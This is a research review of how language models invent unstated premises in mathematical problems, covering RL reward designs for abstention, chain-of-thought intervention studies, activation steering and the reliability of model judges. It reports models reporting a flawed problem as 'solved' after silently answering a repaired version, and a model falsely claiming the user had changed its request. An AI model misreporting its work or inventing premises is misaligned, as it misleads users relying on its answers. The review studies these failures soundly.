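Shi and colleagues measured how ordinary outcome rewards affect refusals. They trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, its instruction-tuned version Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the models on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems, mostly from competitions. A model earned 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, including a refusal.

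The researchers added the "I don't know" instruction from the blackboard problem to every question and counted how often each model gave exactly this reply to unanswerable questions. On 600 unanswerable word problems from the UMWP collection, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models also refused less often after training, and at most 1% of the time on UMWP.

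This is good evidence that outcome rewards can suppress refusals, but the model had already failed to refuse 70% of the problems before this training began, so reinforcement learning made an existing tendency worse. The model may also have learned to ignore the instruction inviting it to say "I don't know", because that instruction came with every problem during ordinary training and following it was never rewarded. Only the exact phrase counted as a refusal, and some of the other responses may have stated an assumption or described the gap in different words, so the fall in refusals does not equal a rise in invented premises.

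Tong and colleagues ran a similar comparison on newer and somewhat larger models. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on examples, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. On the 100-point scale of their missing-premise test, the 8B model's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and the 14B model's from 29.2 to 5.3. Their accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong students, rose from 37% to 65% and from 43% to 69%, respectively. Llama-3.1-8B's missing-premise score rose from 3.3 to 6.2, but it had little room to fall, and the model's AIME accuracy dropped from 8% to 3%.

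A second measure in the same paper weakens the result. On UMWP, the 8B model's behaviour score fell from 33.5 to 8.8, but a separate score for saying "I don't know" rose slightly, from 72.6 to 74.1. Every abstention earns at least 50 points on the behaviour scale, so a score of 8.8 means the model abstained in at most 18% of responses. The two scores must therefore come from different responses or different criteria. How much answer-only training reduces abstention evidently depends on how researchers ask for abstentions and count them.

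### Adding unanswerable problems

As a remedy, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table compares ordinary training with this mixture.

| Model | Refusals on UMWP | Accuracy on GSM8K | Accuracy on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
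| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

The mixture restored refusals in the three larger models, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused far more often than it had before any reinforcement learning. The smallest model hardly learned to refuse until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training.

Accuracy fell moderately on the school problems of GSM8K and more on AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. A drop of seven points on AMC23 is about three problems, although the researchers averaged over eight runs. Excessive refusal may not be the only reason for these drops. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost ten points on AMC23, more than any other model, but refused only 4% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the three Qwen models lost nothing and Llama lost three points.

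Some of the lost accuracy could also come from faulty rewrites, which made up about 13% of the sample the researchers checked. If the whole set is similar, about 1.3% of the items in a mixture with 10% rewritten problems are faulty, and training could reward the model for refusing a solvable problem.

Accuracy on answerable problems falls further as the share of unanswerable problems in training grows. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. Tong and colleagues saw the same effect in short training runs with their own incomplete problems. Raising the share of these problems from 10% to 50% increased the missing-premise score from 28 to 53, but reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 92% to 82% and on AIME from 63% to 53%.

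### What a refusal shows

A model can refuse without having found the gap. In the blackboard problem, a refusal for the wrong reason would have earned the full reward.

Shi and colleagues argue that their models learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge, because the effect spread to factual questions. On unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset, such as where all aliens are located, Qwen2.5-7B's refusals rose from 1% to 94%, although the unanswerable problems it trained on were all mathematical. But the test included no answerable questions, so the result does not show whether the model became better at judging which questions it can answer or just more willing to refuse.

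The evidence is better in mathematics, where the researchers tested both answerable and unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP. It solved 85% of GSM8K, so it can have refused at most 15% of those problems. The model could clearly tell the two groups apart to some extent. It may have done so by finding the missing condition or by noticing something in the wording, and the reward did not depend on which.

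A reward can also depend on the model's explanation. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward of 0.3 for explicitly abstaining on an unanswerable problem, plus 0.7 if a verifier confirms that the model has correctly explained what is missing.

Tong and colleagues' reward gives the model 1 for asking for the missing premise, 0.6 for giving a formula, 0.3 for abstaining, −0.3 for stating an assumption and −1 for making one without saying so. Unlike a plain outcome reward, this gives the model an incentive to state any assumption it makes.

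With this reward, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 on the missing-premise test and Qwen3-14B scored 57.2. Training that rewarded only "I don't know" on incomplete problems gave 48.7 and 49.4, slightly below the 50 a model would score by abstaining on every problem. The five-part reward therefore added a modest amount of more informative behaviour. The 8B model's accuracy on GSM8K was 93.9% with answer-only training, 91.5% with the five-part reward and 88.0% with the simpler reward. The test uses the same five categories as the five-part reward, and Tong and colleagues caution that this reward's advantage over the simpler one holds for this way of scoring.

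### Penalties for wrong answers

Bottman and Oblomkov also used the threshold from the scoring argument as a training reward. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining would be worth the same on average if the penalty were 0.701/0.299 = 2.34 points.

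| Penalty, as a multiple of 2.34 | Training runs | Share of test problems with "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 1 | 6% |
| 4 | 2 | 99% or more in both |

The run at 1.25 times the break-even value closely matches the worked example, since its penalty is 2.9 points and its threshold is about 0.75. The model's accuracy on the training problems started below this threshold but passed it within 40 steps, so answering became worthwhile and the model kept answering.

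When the penalty was four times the break-even value, the threshold was about 0.90, and the model stopped answering before it became that accurate. It said "I don't know" even to problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. With low penalties, it kept answering most problems where its chance of success was below the threshold. An ideal test-taker would decide separately for each problem, but this small model moved largely towards a single policy for all of them. The threshold formula describes the best response to a penalty, but training does not necessarily find that response.

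*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the reward for abstaining instead. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and "I don't know" earns an adjustable amount a. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is more than abstaining earns only if p is greater than (1 + a)/2. With a = 0.5, the threshold is again 0.75.

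Both methods use one fixed threshold during training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) follows Kalai and colleagues' proposal more closely by putting the threshold in the prompt. The aim is for a single model to follow any threshold the user chooses. The paper describes an earlier attempt that failed, and the researchers behind that attempt blamed the noise from sampling thresholds across the whole range. Others have argued that one model lacks the capacity to suit every risk preference.

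All these penalties have the same weakness as the original argument because they depend on whether the final answer matches the key. They can't discourage an invented premise that leads to the right answer. They may still help with underdetermined problems if the model learns to be less sure of an answer that rests on a guess.

### Does reasoning training increase hallucination?

Studies so far suggest that rewarding answers can make models worse at handling incomplete problems. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether training for reasoning increases hallucination in general, and most of the evidence on both sides concerns facts.

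*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TriviaQA. Models that had first learned from long worked examples and then gone through reinforcement learning became more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3. Models that had gone through only one of the two stages mostly became less accurate. MiMo-7B dropped the most, from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA after reinforcement learning alone.

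Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, reached the opposite conclusion on three other tests, TruthfulQA, HaluEval and HalluQA, finding much higher hallucination rates after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long chains of thought. Their comparison also included DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models alone can't explain the disagreement. Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, treat the effect of the full sequence as unresolved.

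The two sides measured different things. Yao and colleagues counted correct answers, but a model that abstains less can give both more correct and more wrong answers. A model that goes from 24 right, 40 wrong and 36 abstentions to 29 right, 60 wrong and 11 abstentions has become more accurate and also hallucinates more. Both groups also compared released models, which differ in more than whether they went through one training stage. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments with stricter controls.

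Reasoning can correct some of a model's factual answers and make others wrong. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning corrected the answer to 11.7% of the questions and made a correct answer wrong on 7.5%. It corrected more answers than it made wrong at all five model sizes tested, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The comparison changes only the prompt, so it measures the effect of reasoning, not of the training behind it.

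Wang and colleagues explain the spoiled answers by contrasting factual questions with mathematics. A model can derive a mathematical answer from the given premises, but thinking longer about an uncertain fact doesn't produce new evidence. Reasoning can't supply the missing premise of an underdetermined problem either. Better factual accuracy may not help with such problems, since a model can recall a forgotten fact but not a condition that the problem omits. DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on SimpleQA, but it seldom abstained on the incomplete school problems in Fan and colleagues' test.

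Tong and colleagues' results show more directly whether the full training sequence protects against invented premises. Shi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning without first training their models on long worked examples, so the missing stage could explain the loss of refusals. Tong and colleagues' two Qwen3 models went through supervised fine-tuning first, but their missing-premise scores still fell sharply once reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers. The larger model, with 14 billion parameters, lost more points than the smaller one. Similar controlled comparisons on much larger models would show whether the effect persists at the scale of the leading systems, whose developers may also reward abstention.

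## Why does a model not stop at the gap while it reasons?

Training that rewards only answers helps explain why models guess, but not what happens in a particular solution when the model reaches a gap. One proposal is that models check their premises only when they have nothing to compute with. Another is that they assume the usual conditions when they recognize a familiar type of problem, and a third is that they treat a false statement as established once they have written it. Researchers have also looked for signs of such failures in the models' internal activity. Much of the evidence concerns false facts or contradictory problems, so it applies to invented premises only by analogy.

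### A number to compute with

Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, took school problems from GSM8K and added to the question a premise that the problem does not contain. In one example, the problem yields a count of 14 items but no prices, and the question asks for the total in dollars. When the added premise was that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that the problem contained no financial information and that the total could not be determined. When the premise was that Jones sells each item for $3, the same model calculated 14 × $3 = $42 without comment. The problem supports neither premise, but only the price can be used to calculate the total.

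The full experiment compared usable and unusable premises in four models, with 150 items for each combination of conditions. Half of the premises concerned a person named in the problem and half concerned someone else. A response counted as flagging the gap if it stated that the answer could not be determined, and as answering if it gave an answer. Some responses did both. The table shows the results for premises about people named in the problem.

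| Model | Flags the gap, unusable → usable | Answers, unusable → usable |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 85% → 55% | 37% → 55% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67% → 47% | 47% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% → 74% | 19% → 40% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 91% → 79% | 23% → 49% |

With both kinds of people included, a usable premise lowered flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised answering by 9 to 37. All 16 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Flagging fell less in the larger model of each family, but none of the models is large by current standards. A program scored the responses by looking for set phrases. Madiraju checked 40 responses by hand and found that the rule for detecting answers missed many of them, mostly in the usable condition. Correcting the rule made the effect larger, though a check of 40 responses can't rule out other errors.

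Only the premise varies, so this is causal evidence that usable material suppresses the objection. It doesn't show that the reasoning is bad in every case. Madiraju points out that $42 can be a sound conditional answer, because the user stated a price, nobody told the model to reject premises in the question, and people normally cooperate by accepting what a speaker takes for granted. Some responses are harder to defend. In a related test with reading passages, models sometimes began their calculation by claiming that the passage stated the added premise, which they didn't need to do to accept it from the user.

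In these experiments the user supplies the number, whereas an invented premise comes from the model. The explanation carries over only if the remaining givens, or the model's own guess, have the same effect as the user's number. The three-values problem does give the model plenty to compute with, since a standard method leads from its three equations to x² + 1. Fan and colleagues' older results partly fit the explanation. GPT-4o abstained far more often when the question was unrelated to the numbers in the text than when one condition was missing and usable numbers remained. But DeepSeek-R1 rarely abstained on formulas with unassigned variables, which also give a solver nothing to compute with, though the scoring may have contributed to that.

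The same models behaved differently as judges. Madiraju deleted a necessary step from some worked solutions, inserted a made-up supporting fact into others, and asked the models whether the answer followed. The prediction was that judges would accept an invented fact more readily than a gap, but the largest model did the reverse, rejecting 29% of the solutions with an invented fact and only 5% of those with a deleted step. The four models accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. Accepting these is often defensible, because a reader can infer some missing steps from the rest. The smaller models' results are little evidence for or against the prediction, because one of them called 148 of 150 solutions valid.

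Telling a model to check first did not fix the problem either. When Gemma-4-E2B had to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding, its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 0.608 to 0.392, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly labelled REJECT fell from 0.300 to 0.050. This was one prompt on one small model, so better instructions could still help.

### Noticing a flaw and answering anyway

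A missing check can't be the whole explanation, because a model can notice a gap and still answer. DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt about nearly all of Fan and colleagues' incomplete school problems but still answered most of them. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, found that some current models do the same with problems whose conditions conflict.

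They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid problem and a version with one change that makes it physically impossible. In one pair, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads imply that the beam's left end lifts by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge shows it 2.84 mm lower than before. Models had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and nothing in the prompt warned them of flaws.

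GPT-6-Astra and Fable 5.1 both reported that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the other data. GPT-6-Astra chose "cannot solve", but Fable 5.1 set the reading aside, calculated the answers for a lifted beam and chose "solved". Sonnet 5 took the reading to confirm that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the reading.

GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Haiku 4.5 rejected two. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 replies. All 12 replies stated the flaw, and 11 of them answered a corrected problem but reported the original as solved. Eight of those 11 concerned beams of the kind just described, so they cover few distinct situations. Older models failed in other ways. On 14 problems, Sonnet 5 ran a check that should have exposed the flaw, then drew the wrong conclusion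 from it.

A reply that openly sets a reading aside has not invented a premise, because the reader can see the change. Its status is still wrong, and a program that reads only the status would miss the repair. The available labels may contribute to this error. A model that has repaired a problem can solve it in some sense, so "cannot solve" may seem inaccurate. When Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for a description of the defect, rejection rose significantly in three of four models. However, the retest changed the label and the request for an explanation together, and three models also solved fewer of the valid problems.

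### Conditions that come with a familiar problem

A model that has seen many problems of one type may assume that their usual conditions hold in a new one. If so, models should go wrong most often when a problem looks familiar but differs in an essential condition, and the conditions they wrongly assume should be those of the familiar version.

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, tested this with 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection. They wrote two slightly edited versions of each problem, one that the original method still solves and one that needs a new method. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94% of the originals, 95% of the first kind of version and 78% of the second. All 18 models tested did worse on the second kind. The drop alone proves little, because those versions are also harder, so the wrong solutions are more informative than the scores.

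One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table are sitting in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three are chosen in a specific order, and the first must be sitting next to the second and the second next to the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly inferred that all three must sit consecutively, then gave 1/12 again. But the second person must also be in the middle, which happens in one third of those cases, so the correct answer is 1/36. The model in effect assumed that consecutive seating was enough, as it is in the original problem.

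In 20 repeated attempts, the same model solved this problem ten times and made this mistake about three times. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors manually and estimate that such recall caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, on problems where the model had solved an easier version. These rough figures include cases where a model used an old technique without importing any condition. Models less often just repeated the old answer. For most models, fewer than a tenth of the errors matched the original problem's answer.

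An experiment in the same study supports the idea that familiar solutions affect a model's answers. Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt before asking the altered one. This corrected many wrong answers but also turned some right answers into wrong ones, and the net gain was below five percentage points for most models. Almost any change to a prompt will flip some answers, so not every new error comes from the misleading example.

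A model can even override a condition that the problem states explicitly when the problem resembles a familiar one. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, collected 84 altered competition problems and 80 altered puzzles. In one problem, z is a positive real number, but models treated it as a complex number of modulus 4. In a puzzle about "permanently infertile" rabbits, a model took the infertility to be temporary, which restored the well-known Fibonacci problem. Another puzzle states that it is not the Tower of Hanoi, and a model dismissed the statement as a typo.

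Many of these failures came after the model had registered the altered condition. Qwen3-235B solved 65% of the puzzles without a long chain of thought and 38% with one. Yet a language model acting as judge found that the opening paragraphs reflected the condition correctly in 97% of the attempts with long reasoning. Most reasoning models in the study did worse than their ordinary counterparts, though Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same in both modes.

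Jang and colleagues also cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning short. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 51% on altered problems from the AIME competition but fell from 73% to 29% on the originals. Long reasoning therefore caused some of the errors on the altered problems. It may have done so by reviving a familiar template, but this is less certain because many alterations make a problem easier, so extra reasoning has less to contribute. The researchers could not identify which part of the training produces the effect.

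A remembered answer may also shape the steps that lead to it. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites existing problems to ask for a different quantity, and reports that models sometimes give the original answer anyway. In one example, a model correctly derives 100 − 101 = −1, writes that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then writes that 100 − |−1| equals 20. The expression equals 99, but 20 was the answer to the original problem. The model seems to have added the unstated requirement that the result be positive in order to reach 20. Models gave the original answer less often on newer tests, which they are less likely to have seen in training. This fits the explanation that they remember the answers, although the tests also differ in other ways.

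Recall does not explain every invented premise. It can hardly explain the false edges in random graphs. In the blackboard problem, a model that restored the deleted condition would have answered 7, not 37.

### After a false statement enters the chain

A wrong statement does more damage if later steps build on it without checking. The most direct test is to put a false statement into a model's chain of thought and let it continue. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports the largest such experiment, which used nine open reasoning models and 600 mathematical problems that all nine had solved. The researchers interrupted each correct chain at five points, made one of seven kinds of change, and had the model complete the altered chain eight times.

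One kind of change was a fabricated mathematical fact. In one problem, placing a 5 before a two-digit number gives 12 less than nine times that number. The researchers inserted the claim that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model immediately wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. Models usually recovered, and in most settings they got nearly all problems right in at least five of the eight continuations. Changes early in the chain did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least reliably.

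These results count against a strong version of the proposal, in which a model treats anything it has written as settled. However, the problem contradicts the inserted claim about two-digit numbers, so rereading the givens can expose the error. Rereading would not expose "P has degree 2" in the same way, because nothing in the three-values problem contradicts it.

Madiraju found much weaker recovery when the false material was a number that later steps needed. Madiraju either deleted or changed one intermediate value in Gemma-4-E2B's chains of thought.

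| Position in the chain | Correct answer after deletion | Correct answer after change |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 42% | 19% |
| Middle | 78% | 23% |
| Late | 98% | 35% |

The model flagged the changed value only 34% of the time, although it could have checked the value against the problem. A model has to recalculate a missing number but can carry on with a wrong one, the same contrast as between the Ohio premise and the $3 price. The two studies used different models and insertions, so their recovery rates are not directly comparable.

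In both studies the researchers wrote the error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show why this matters in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*. They inserted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four open models. With three models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the mistake ran through the whole chain of thought but the final answer was still right in 55% to 78% of cases on GSM8K. The chain openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. In one example, the chain of thought ended with $20, but the model gave the correct final answer of $18.

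Phan and colleagues' figures imply that when the same models made errors of their own, at most about 11% of the reasoning chains led to the right final answer. An inserted error is one the model would probably not have made, in a problem it can usually solve. When the error is its own, the model has already failed to catch it with whatever checks it makes. Experiments with inserted errors therefore probably overstate how often a model would abandon a premise it invented itself.

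Factual errors in a model's chain of thought are also hard to correct. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied questions about internet standards, where they could check whether each claim was true. They edited chains of thought that led to false answers. The models accepted 71.83% of the edits in their later reasoning, but reversed the false answer in only 22.5% of the cases. After accepting a correction, a model often returned to the old claim or produced a new false one.

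The two lines of research disagree about expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check". Von Recum and colleagues think they are important in helping models recover. Doubt rose sharply after most of their insertions, and when they paraphrased a chain in a more assertive style, doubt fell to about half its usual level and accuracy dropped. Lu and colleagues found about twice as many reflective passages in chains that gave a false answer to a sound question as in correct chains, and they argue that reflection reinforced the errors.

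Both observations can be right. Doubt helps when rereading the problem can resolve it, as with the two-digit number, but not when the necessary information is missing. The evidence that doubt itself has a causal effect is also not strong. Paraphrasing changes much else about a text, and it shortened many of the chains by around 60%. When von Recum and colleagues added only the word "Wait" after a fabricated fact in logic problems, recovery improved by at most about one percentage point. Many models had little room to improve, and the same word helped much more after a passage on an unrelated topic.

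The surrounding reasoning can also cause errors even when nobody has inserted anything into it. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* examined wrong solutions by two models with 4 billion parameters. A larger model located the faulty step and turned the fact in it into a separate question. For nearly 70% of the wrong solutions, the model that wrote the solution answered that question correctly. The paper concludes that in these cases the context caused the models to get a known fact wrong.

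Part of this figure could come from giving the model a second try, since a model that occasionally gets a fact wrong will usually get it right when asked again, whatever the context. Using a different judge also lowers the share for Qwen3-4B-Instruct from about 68% to 59%. A further experiment added irrelevant conditions to problems, which reduced that model's accuracy on GSM8K from 90% to 75%. This is causal evidence of distraction, provided that the added conditions left the answers unchanged. However, the main finding is about facts the model knows, not conditions missing from a problem.

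### Evidence from inside the model

Phan and colleagues looked for the process behind the silent corrections. They averaged a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text, over final answers in which it had silently recovered from an inserted error. They then subtracted the average for answers to the same problems with no inserted error, and called the difference a "critique vector". Adding this vector to the activations during generation made models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse.

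This intervention shows that something represented in that direction influences error detection. The vector comes from arithmetic slips, which violate a rule the model has learned well. The experiments did not test incomplete problems, and noticing that a theorem needs a bound on the degree and that the problem gives none may depend on quite different processes.

Sun and colleagues measured internal activity during what they call reasoning hallucinations. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, and a standard technique shows which word the model would produce next if it stopped at any given layer. Their "reasoning score" measures how much the predictions at selected late layers differ from the final layer's prediction, averaged over the words of a step. They interpret a low score as shallow pattern matching, because the prediction had already settled before the final layer,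 and a higher score as deeper reasoning.

The score was validated on school problems with irrelevant but plausible remarks added. Steps in which a remark had misled a 7-billion-parameter model scored lower than the model's other steps. The score fluctuated more in the early steps of wrong chains of thought than in those of correct ones. Very high scores often marked steps in which the model replaced something correct with something false.

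Later steps of wrong chains also drew more heavily on earlier steps with unusually low or high scores. Sun and colleagues describe this as backtracking to flawed steps, which would fit the idea that old errors keep their influence. But their measure classifies a step as flawed based only on its score, whether or not it contains an error. All these patterns are correlations, and hard problems could produce both unstable scores and wrong answers without either causing the other. The data also include scientific and factual questions, and Sun and colleagues did not analyze invented premises separately.

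An experiment with poems comes closest to showing how a model can mistake its own content for something the prompt gave it. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers asked a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 for a haiku about a quark and injected the concept "antibiotic" into its activations. Even when warned about the true topic, the model wrote in its chain of thought that the user had first asked for a quark and then corrected the request to antibiotics. It then wrote a haiku about antibiotics.

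No such correction existed, so the model had attributed to the user something that came from its own altered activations. In other runs, the model instead presented the injected topic as the original request, but the final poem was always about that topic. The cause is known here because the researchers injected it. A strong expectation that a polynomial is quadratic might have a similar effect in an ordinary mathematical problem, but nobody injects that expectation, and the experiment does not show that one arising from training would be strong enough.

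## How can an invented premise be found in a finished solution?

A reader can look for an invented premise by working out which conditions the solution's argument needs and checking where each one comes from. This check uses only the written argument, which doesn't show what happened inside the model.

### Tracing each condition to its source

The check has four steps:

1. List the givens, including what kind of object each symbol stands for.
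2. Go through the solution and note every condition that a step needs, whether or not the solution states it.
3. Find a source for each condition, which can be a given, a proof earlier in the solution, or a theorem whose own hypotheses hold.
4. Remove any condition without a source, and look for a case that satisfies the problem but breaks the conclusion.

The expert graders of *AdvancedMathBench* similarly accept a step only if it follows from earlier steps, stated assumptions or standard results whose conditions hold.

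The table shows the first three steps applied to the faulty solution of P(x²) = P(x)², which gives x² as the only real polynomial that satisfies the equation.

| Condition that the solution uses | Source |
|---|---|
| P is a real polynomial | Given |
| P(x²) = P(x)² for every x | Given |
| Polynomials that agree everywhere have the same coefficients | Theorem, and its hypotheses hold |
| P(x) = ax² + bx + d with a ≠ 0 | None |

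The last condition means that P has degree 2, and the formula alone can introduce it into a solution. Other notation can hide conditions too. Dividing by a number requires it to be nonzero, and writing "the largest element" requires one to exist.

Without this condition, P could have any degree. If P(x) = x³, the left side of the equation is (x²)³ = x⁶ and the right side is (x³)² = x⁶. So x³ is also a solution, and the claim that x² is the only one is false. A counterexample has to come from the cases that the premise excludes, and it makes sense to try the simplest of these first.

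A solution may still be unsound if the reader finds no counterexample. The condition may follow from the givens, in which case the reader can supply the missing derivation. But the conclusion may also be true even though the argument doesn't prove it. In the remainder problem, the answer x² + 1 is right for every polynomial with the three given values, so it has no counterexample. The intermediate claim that P equals x² + 1 is wrong, because P could also be x² + 1 + x(x − 1)(x − 2). A reader should therefore test intermediate claims as well as the final answer.

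An invented premise can be harder to find when the theorem is true, because the theorem then has no counterexample. In one *AdvancedMathBench* problem, a model had to prove that the circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves that enclose a given area. The model argued that a shortest curve must have constant curvature and must therefore be a circle, and concluded that the circle is the shortest curve. The proof assumes that a shortest curve exists, and the expert grader marked this as a fatal error.

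The gap becomes obvious if the reader tries the same reasoning on another problem. If N is the largest positive integer, then N² can't exceed N, so N must be 1. This inference is valid, but it doesn't prove that 1 is the largest positive integer, because there is no largest one.

The same proof contains a harmless sign error four steps before the fatal error. *AdvancedMathBench* tells its graders to keep checking after the first error, because a later one is often what invalidates the proof.

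### An automatic search for warning phrases

Tracing every condition by hand takes time and expertise. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried to automate part of the work with a premise audit, and ran it on the eight proofs they had already read by hand. A program searches each proof for phrases such as "well-known", "fundamental result", "standard argument" and "clearly". It sends each sentence containing such a phrase to a small language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, along with about 300 characters of surrounding text. The model confirms the sentence as faulty only if it makes a nontrivial claim that the argument depends on and the text provided contains no proof or citation for that claim.

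The search flagged six sentences. The model confirmed five, and all five were unsupported according to the hand audit. A formatting error kept the model from judging the sixth. The five confirmed sentences came from only four of the proofs, so this method missed the unsupported claims in the other four.

Those four are the proofs that apply a result or formula outside its proper setting without comment, so nothing in their wording signals the error. The audit would also miss the faulty solution of the functional equation, since "let P(x) = ax² + bx + d" contains none of the phrases.

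Banerjee and Bhattacharjee propose a second pass that compares the hypotheses of each named theorem with the situation in the proof. They did not build it, but they estimate that it would have caught three of the four missed proofs. The fourth relies on a formula that has no name to search for.

Five correct flags out of five are also weak evidence of precision, since that result is compatible with a true rate of only about 48%. Every proof in the sample contained an unsupported claim, so the test couldn't measure how often the audit raises false alarms on sound proofs, which also use words like "clearly". A single reader assigned the labels, and nobody else checked them.

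### Language models as judges

A language model can also judge a whole proof without a list of phrases to look for. VerifierBench, the part of *AdvancedMathBench* that tests such judges, contains 888 model-written proofs. Experts with doctoral-level training labelled each proof and marked its errors. The table shows results from July 2026 for six of the eleven configurations.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
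|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% |

No configuration rejected more than 74% of the invalid proofs. A judge's approval is also less reliable when fewer of the proofs it checks are valid. If half are valid, about 75% of the proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts are valid, compared with 61% for Claude Opus 4.8. If only a fifth are valid, as may happen with very hard problems, the figure for GPT-5.5-xhigh drops to about 42%.

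These rates may understate how well the judges catch serious errors, because the researchers chose plausible proofs that were hard to judge and counted a proof as invalid even if its only flaw was a small, repairable slip. But a judge can reject a proof for the wrong reason, so a reader can't rely on the verdict alone to find the unsupported premise. When the researchers also scored whether the judge had found and explained the right errors, with partial credit, GPT-5.5-xhigh's score on invalid proofs fell from 73.3 to 55.1.

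Judges also raise false alarms. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often rejected proofs for skipping steps that mathematicians conventionally omit, or for stating something in an equivalent way. Like human readers, judges therefore have trouble telling a convention from an added condition.

Other studies have found that models are lenient judges. In Madiraju's study, small models accepted most solutions with a deleted step. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with 48 human experts on proofs of university-level problems. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 points too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

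A grading rubric can also contain an unsupported condition. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro helped write Gonzalez and colleagues' rubrics, and human experts revised them. One of the problems concerns a graph with n vertices and a positive constant α, in which any n/2 vertices have at least n/2 + αn neighbours. A rubric for this problem deducts points from a proof that assumes α < 1/2 instead of deriving it from the hypothesis. But the hypothesis implies only that α is at most 1/2, because no set can have more than n neighbours. In a graph with four vertices, all joined to each other, any two vertices have all four as neighbours, so α can equal 1/2. The slip is harmless, but readers should also check that the conditions in a reference solution or rubric follow from the problem's hypotheses.

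### Why one error in 112 is not a detection rate

GPT-5.5-xhigh wrongly accepted 112 invalid proofs in VerifierBench. *AdvancedMathBench* classifies only one of these as an assumption error, a misapplied theorem, and none as an added condition. These counts are not enough to show that the model catches almost every invented premise.

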